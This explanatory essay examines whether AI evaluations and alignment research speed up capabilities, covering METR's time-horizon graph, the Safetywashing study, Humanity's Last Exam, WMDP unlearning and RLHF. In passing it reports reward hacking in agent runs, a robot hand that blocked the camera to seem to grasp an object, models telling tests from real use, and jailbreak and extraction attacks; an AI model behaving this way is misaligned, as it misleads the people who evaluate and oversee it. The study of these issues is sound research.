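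*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with 97 tasks from HCAST (another METR collection) and 66 very short tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, with more than 800 attempts in all, and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It relied on estimates for the rest.

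Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 1 down to 0 as tasks get longer:

$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big((\log h-\log t)\cdot\beta\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes people, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The fit also gives $h$, the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

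Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of three tasks. It succeeds six times on a task that takes people 15 minutes, four times on a one-hour task and twice on a four-hour task. The best fit has $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ of about 0.79, using natural logarithms. For the four-hour task, the formula gives $\sigma((\ln 60-\ln 240)\times 0.79)$, or about 0.25, which matches two successes in eight. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon, from the same curve, is about ten minutes.

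Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes. It can't necessarily do half of all one-hour tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

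Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. When they applied the same method to models' published scores on SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was about 70 days, half the doubling time they found on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks. Developers' efforts to raise their SWE-bench Verified scores could also have contributed.

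### Fourteen tasks with public topics

METR keeps many task files private, mainly to protect the accuracy of the test. But it has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that these were enough for a company to raise its models' horizons. During 2025 the best models' horizons went from about one hour to more than four. Only 14 tasks in METR's data took people between one and four hours, and most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could pay for practice tasks on those topics without seeing METR's own. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon noticeably.

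shash42 did not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. AI companies have other reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning, and OpenAI had openly said that it was targeting both. That is a problem for the measure even if nobody games it, because horizons on the skills that companies work on hardest may say little about other kinds of work.

shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves gave an exponential trend as well. A likelier cause was that METR's tasks were spread evenly across the doublings of length while models' raw scores improved at a steady rate. Another METR employee, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks was among the measure's main limitations.

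METR's estimates for individual models are uncertain. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks tends to shift the estimates for all models in the same direction.

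Progress looks more dramatic when measured in time horizons than in success rates. In the example above, doubling the agent's horizon to two hours with the same $\beta$ would raise its average success on the three tasks only from 50% to 61%. A commenter on shash42's post made this point with real models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and o3 about 66%, yet Opus's horizon was nearly three times as long. The commenter thought a graph of the raw scores might have suited people who argue that AI progress is disappointing.

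### Whether METR should have published the graph

On a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, one reader found METR's measurements very helpful for predicting AI progress but called them "approximately the last benchmark I want the labs to be optimizing". A model scores higher by working independently through long tasks, and the tasks are relevant to AI research itself. The reader accepted that companies could run similar tests internally, but worried that a well-known public score would give them something to compete over.

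A METR researcher who had worked on the original paper replied in a personal capacity that AI companies already believe in self-improving AI and explicitly aim for it, while the public does not know that it could be technically feasible within a few years. The researcher said that telling the public what companies believe helps policymakers respond, and that METR also helps companies write safety policies. The researcher conceded that drawing attention to such a measure during a period of hype would almost unavoidably add to the hype.

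The same researcher said that if faster self-improvement were the main effect, companies would be asking METR how to make models better agents, business customers would choose between models by time horizon, and companies would plan to reach a 16-hour horizon in a particular quarter. METR had also tried to limit the competition by not publishing a ranking and not colouring the points on the graph by company.

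An employee of a leading AI company said in the discussion that outsiders overestimate how much companies care about benchmarks, since ordinary users choosing between two models don't know the scores. The employee said the company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, and had been open about them, but METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it". The employee has an interest in saying so, but the account fits shash42's observation that companies have their own reasons to work on these skills. If both are right, companies were already competing on these skills, and METR's graph adds little to their motivation.

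METR's time-horizon graph may influence investors. In a January 2026 article for the venture capital firm Sequoia, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang cited METR and called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of the tasks in METR's suite, cites this article and compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore later called his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company invested enough to keep up with the curve. The essayist thinks the same is happening in AI, and is now less proud of having contributed a task.

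The METR researcher answered the comparison with Moore's law by arguing that chip companies could plan for the next generation of chips, while it is much harder to plan for a particular time horizon. A commenter on the essay went further and argued that AI progress follows scaling laws, which do not depend on anyone's will. That argument is less convincing, because someone has to decide to pay for the scaling. The Sequoia article is good evidence that at least one important investor used the graph to make the case for investing. But it doesn't establish that Sequoia or anyone else invested more than they would have without the graph, and AI companies had plenty of other evidence to show investors by then.

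The graph's benefits are just as hard to measure. The essay's author concedes that governments seem to learn from evidence like it. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. If so, the graph may be worse than the METR researcher thinks, because it could excite investors without informing policymakers much.

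### Christiano's case for sharing

METR's approach follows an argument that Paul Christiano had made two years earlier in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He guessed that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Besides scores, he wanted evaluators to share tasks, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results.

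He thought most of the danger over the next few years came from people being taken by surprise. A developer that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful developer can make mistakes, such as assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Unless there is a disaster first, governments will respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

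Christiano also had a separate argument about agents, which in 2023 were usually language models that worked through a task in written steps, each of which people could read and judge. He thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and that such agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. So he didn't mind much if information about agents made them better, although he would not have recommended speeding them up on purpose.

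One critic replied that developers would instead train agents end to end by reinforcement learning in complex environments. That prediction has held up much better. Reward hacking is now common enough that before METR publishes a time horizon, it checks agents' runs for reward hacking and has several people review suspicious cases.

His other reason for tolerating faster agents was the trade described in the first section, in which speeding up AI by a day now gives back half a day later. He thought any estimate from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. If a later day is worth two of today's, the result could be anything from a full day lost to 0.8 of a day gained, so his own figures do not settle whether the acceleration is harmful.

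The case for publishing time horizons can be made without the argument about agents, as long as outsiders learn much more from the results than developers do. That is plausible for a graph, but less plausible for MLE-bench, which gave developers a complete set of tasks with a grader.

### Harder tasks and tests of judgment

METR's suite became too easy even though METR kept tasks private. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged version as "nearly saturated". In May METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks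 and an interview with an employee.

In November METR published results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the trend in the 2025 paper.

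Models did worse where no program could check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

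Developers could turn a Kaggle competition into a training environment much more easily than they could the evaluation-design task, because a program can grade thousands of competition entries, while METR's researchers have to read and judge each evaluation design.

METR has also begun to measure how much AI helps people. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. They randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Developers can't easily practise on a test like this, because every run takes up most of a person's day.

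Direct evidence from inside companies is more informative still, and can differ greatly from the benchmark trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from another index of AI capability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These extrapolations are not METR's measurements, but people draw this kind of inference from its graph.

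Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and kept the right to remove anything that was not already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This somewhat supports Christiano's view that headline findings help competitors much less than they help the public. But the public now has to rely on METR's account of much of the evidence behind those findings.

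## The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks and its test of what counts as safety progress

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that Dan Hendrycks co-founded, has argued for years that safety researchers should try not to make AI more capable in general. It has also helped to write Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the best-known exams for AI models. Developers want their models to answer as many of its 2,500 expert questions as possible. An earlier benchmark, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and its makers want researchers to bring scores down.

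### Safety relative to capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to improve safety relative to general capability, and to measure both. They added that more cautious researchers could try not to raise general capability at all.

Measuring both safety and capabilities matters because they often rise together. One of the paper's safety metrics is how well a model detects unusual inputs, and more accurate image classifiers tend to do this better. A method that only makes a classifier more accurate will therefore improve this metric without making the model any safer than ordinary progress would have.

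Several popular safety goals look doubtful by this rule. Training a model on people's preferences tends to make it more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident). Making models more accurate is ordinary capability research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration instead.

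Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to study, and that they can leave improving capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results later. Others argue that a company with good motives has to build powerful AI before its competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any company could reliably keep a large lead. They thought that even if one could, spending more on safety research might reduce the risk further.

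### How the Safetywashing study works

The rule is useful only if researchers can tell whether a safety metric measures anything besides capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They used 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which predict text and haven't been further trained as assistants.

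They first gave each model a capability score. They collected its results on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight, then

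$$\text{capability score}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j^2=1$$

If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 to 4.85. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one of the 12 benchmarks usually did well on the others.

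For each safety benchmark, the team arranged the scoring so that higher meant safer. It then calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. With $n$ models and no ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between model $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The table below illustrates this with five of the chat models. The capability scores are real, but the results on the two safety tests are invented.

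| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness test (rank) | Jailbreak test (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 72 (2) | 50 (3) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 80 (1) | 35 (5) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 55 (4) | 70 (1) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 60 (3) | 45 (4) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 30 (5) | 60 (2) |

On the truthfulness test, four models rank one place away from their capability rank and the fifth has the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. On the jailbreak test, which measures how well a model resists prompts that try to get around its safety training, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30%. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model, but that would probably not improve its jailbreak score.

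Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

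| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
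| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for building weapons | −88.6% |

The study includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues concluded that both are simply capability benchmarks. For ethics benchmarks, the correlation with capabilities depended on what the benchmark tested. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but they were also more sycophantic.

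The makers of a benchmark can't control how companies use it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions and a set of clearer ones for comparison. Scores on the clearer questions mostly follow capability (76.8%), but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for one of its models.

### What the correlations don't show about training

The study is good evidence that more capable models score higher on many safety benchmarks, but it doesn't show that training on those benchmarks would make a model more capable. Capable models do well on QuALITY because they read well, but a model that practised on QuALITY might only get better at QuALITY. The Tülu 3 team's training, for example, raised scores on the matching tests more reliably than it raised the average across all the team's evaluations. Some of the training problems came from MATH, whose correlation with the capability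 score was 61.5%, well below that of ETHICS. A benchmark's correlation is therefore a poor guide to how useful developers will find it for training.

The correlation also depends on how researchers score the answers. Ren and colleagues tested calibration on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, using both the Brier score and root mean square calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have a calibration error of 0. But their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09, because the second model answers more questions correctly. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the calibration error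 had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer who trained on the MMLU questions would be using the same material whichever measure was used.

A low or negative correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is safe to train on. WMDP's correlation is −88.6% because its scores are reversed, so a model does better by getting more answers wrong. Without the reversal, it would be +88.6%, almost the same as QuALITY's. Anyone who wanted a model to know more about weapons could train it on the correct answers, however the benchmark is scored. A low correlation may also just mean that a benchmark measures something badly, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality.

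The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Eight of the 26 chat models are versions of Qwen-1.5, so the sample is less varied than it looks. A reader on an AI safety forum pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety work, which could produce a correlation even if capability didn't improve safety. If companies started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to the questions. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and might not hold for future models, and described them as a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow.

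The method is much better suited to helping safety researchers choose what to work on. If a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, they can probably work on something else. To find out whether releasing a benchmark would speed up capabilities, Ren and colleagues would have had to train a model on it and measure what else improved, which they did not do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, so the test could no longer separate them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a much harder exam to give researchers and policymakers a clear measure of what models could do. The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI and intended it to be the last broad academic exam with fixed answers needed to test models.

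Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. One question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and others cover category theory and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. The team tried each submission on several leading models and generally rejected the question if the models answered it correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers. The team published 2,500 questions and held back others to check whether developers were fitting their models to the public ones.

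OpenAI's o1 had the paper's highest score on the full exam, 8.0%. The scores were low partly by design, because the team had used o1 and other models to reject easy questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't used to reject questions, got 13.4% of the text-only questions right. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%.

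The comparison is not exact, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and o1 could not. But the team had tried to remove questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, so tools are unlikely to explain most of the 66-point rise.

There may not be much room left for improvement. When outside experts reviewed a sample of the public questions, they disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. If the experts were right every time, a perfect model would score only about 85%. The Center and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

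Models improved enormously on HLE, but it is unclear whether HLE helped them improve. A commenter on an AI safety forum suggested that training on hard physics questions might make a model smarter in general, or might only teach it physics trivia. The commenter added that the questions might also help researchers find out by trial and error which training methods work best, unless models memorise the answers, making the scores meaningless.

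Most of HLE's questions have short, exact answers that another AI model can check, so developers could use them for reinforcement learning. But 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects make a small training set, and learning a specialized fact, such as one about a hummingbird's tendons, is unlikely to help a model with anything else. The mathematics questions may be more useful for training, since Phan and colleagues chose them to test reasoning that applies in many fields.

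HLE is probably more useful for comparing methods than for training. For example, *SCOPE* (2025), which describes a way of improving AI agents by evolving their prompts, includes HLE among its benchmarks. HLE covers more subjects than GPQA or FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, but both came out before it, and developers also have their own internal tests. Without HLE, developers would probably have compared their models on other hard exams and made much the same progress.

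### The dispute over biology and chemistry

In July 2025 researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, argued that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues then had several experts review a sample of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted every question that any one reviewer objected to. They argued that one reviewer is not enough, because a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed.

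The errors started an argument on an AI safety forum about whether safety researchers should write such questions. One commenter said that people who care about safety should leave benchmarks to capability researchers. Another replied that decision-makers need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, and that AI companies are unlikely to compete on tests of those skills.

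The critic answered that HLE's questions aren't about misuse. Phan and colleagues had banned anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam tests general biology and chemistry, which even a responsible company would want its models to know. The defender accepted this and said tests specific to misuse were fine but a generic one like HLE was "much worse".

The ban made HLE safer to publish but weakened the argument that it helps safety. A high biology score shows that a model knows a lot of biology, but policymakers would need a different test to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon. The exam is still almost as attractive to developers despite its wrong answers, because a score can rise a long way even when 18% of the answers are in doubt.

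HLE is not an example of safetywashing, because Phan and colleagues openly present it as a test of capability. But when researchers wanted to advance capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of other people were already doing so. HLE is hard to reconcile with that reply, since plenty of other people were also writing hard exams. Ren and colleagues offer a possible defence when they say that benchmarks both set up a competition between developers and provide information that can guide policy. HLE is consistent with the Center's rule if policymakers gained more from the information than developers gained from the competition. Phan and colleagues expected it to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point, but they do not mention what developers might do with it when they discuss its impact. They also warned that a high score would not by itself show that a model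 could do research independently, which limits how much policymakers can learn from it.

### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) were much more careful about what they published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). AI companies already tested their models for dangerous knowledge, but mostly in private, so outside researchers had no common way to measure the problem or compare solutions. The team, which included the Center and Scale AI, spent over $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

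The team sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is textbook science, which models should keep, and the highest is instructions for making a weapon, which the team would not publish. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes techniques for reconstructing viruses. This knowledge comes before the most dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms part of it, so a model that lacks it probably can't help much with a weapon. Having this knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

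The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export-control rules. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, which is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones.

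Li and colleagues also published a method for removing the knowledge, called contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT). It works on a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. The team gave the original model two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and the other that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, $h$, that roughly represents not knowing the subject. The training then minimises the average of

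$$\|M(x_f)-(M_0(x_f)+c\,h)\|^2+\alpha\,\|M(x_r)-M_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $M$ stands for the activations of the model being trained and $M_0$ for those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text, $x_f$, towards the novice direction, and $c$ sets how far. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations on harmless text from Wikipedia, $x_r$, close to those of the original model. The team did not train on the WMDP questions themselves, because they wanted to remove the model's knowledge of the whole subject and not just the answers to the test.

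On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT reduced the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The older method that reduced the biology score most still left it at 45.2%, and it lowered the MMLU score more than CUT did. On the larger Yi-34B, CUT reduced the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%.

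The damage was greater in neighbouring subjects, where Zephyr-7B also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which doctors and security staff need. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could give approved users the original model and everyone else the version that had undergone unlearning. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

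An automated attack that extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the team tried only one question from each of two subjects. They recommended unlearning mainly to companies that keep their models' weights private, because people who can retrain a model may be able to restore the knowledge.

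WMDP could still help someone make a model more dangerous, since its questions and answers are public. But Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive material, and a low-skilled person could find much of the rest by searching online, so the release probably added little to what such a person could already do. Researchers who compete on WMDP as intended are trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without losing anything else, whereas those who compete on HLE are trying to make models more capable.

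## Human feedback and step-by-step labels: alignment data that raised capability

Alignment work aims to make AI systems do what people want, which also makes them better products. Most of it is therefore harder to separate from capability research than the removal of weapons knowledge is. Two kinds of data from OpenAI's alignment work also improved capabilities. People's choices between pairs of answers helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Labels on 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which OpenAI released in 2023, helped a model pick out correct solutions, though the developers of later reasoning models mostly relied on a cheaper method.

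### Turning comparisons into a training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for scoring what the system does. This rule is easy to write for a video game but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, where a simple rule will probably leave out something people care about and so allow reward hacking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this by learning the rule from people's judgments, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

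The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and both organisations presented the project as safety research. OpenAI warned in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that getting a complex goal slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017) described the work as the first result of their collaboration on technical AI safety. But Christiano and colleagues also wanted reinforcement learning to work on more tasks, and wrote that removing the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

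A person watches two clips of the AI agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, scores each moment of a clip. If the scores in clip A add up to $R_A$ and those in clip B to $R_B$, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, which makes the predicted chance that the person chooses A about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a choice that was given a lower probability changes the reward model more. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn higher predicted rewards, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

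A person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand and got a less elegant flip. But people's judgments could also mislead the agent. A robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

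### From backflips to chatbots

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a project of OpenAI's alignment team. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Forty contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's commercial service, so the model was trained on the kinds of tasks that customers asked for.

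The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT was also more honest in some ways. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

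On some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Researchers call a loss of performance from safety training an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training.

These test results don't support Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning that training on people's preferences tends to make models more capable. RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful without improving its test results, and the comparison they recommend between safety and general capability could easily miss such an effect. Usefulness still affects the pace of AI development because it brings in customers and investors.

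When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, the company said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, and it credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year, so ChatGPT's sudden popularity did not depend on a new breakthrough in scale.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

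Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can't judge the results. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would move on to the harder one. Some proposed solutions to the harder problem, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques as the simple version.

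He also thought the commercial effect was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive sooner by perhaps a few days.

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. The critic cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. The critic added that other labs had been slow to adopt RLHF, except for Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI.

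Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Christiano compared two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought the difference was modest. OpenAI had trained only text-davinci-003 against a reward model. But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, so both models had learned from human ratings. In a cleaner comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT beat a baseline trained only on example answers about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but they measured it by the same kind of preference that InstructGPT had been trained to satisfy.

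The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose erratic behaviour in early 2023 seemed to make it commercially unviable. The critic suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but others blamed poor training data.

Other companies might have used RLHF in a chatbot soon anyway. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022), DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback. Sparrow is good evidence that ChatGPT had a close substitute, but weaker evidence that RLHF would have arrived without safety researchers, because DeepMind's safety team had helped develop the method in 2017.

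Christiano and the critic ended up closer to agreement than they began. The $10 billion was only 2 to 5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment in 2023. Christiano guessed that human-level AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounted for half of the critic's figure, it brought human-level AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks.

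Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work had done harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. But the benefits of his early start were smaller than he had hoped. He had expected techniques such as debate to start working with fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he had thought. He considered this the strongest argument against the value of his work, since he could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

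### Grading each step of a solution

OpenAI's step-by-step labels were meant to make models' reasoning more reliable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision trains it only on whether each solution reached the right answer, while process supervision trains it on which steps were right. A model trained on outcomes can get credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

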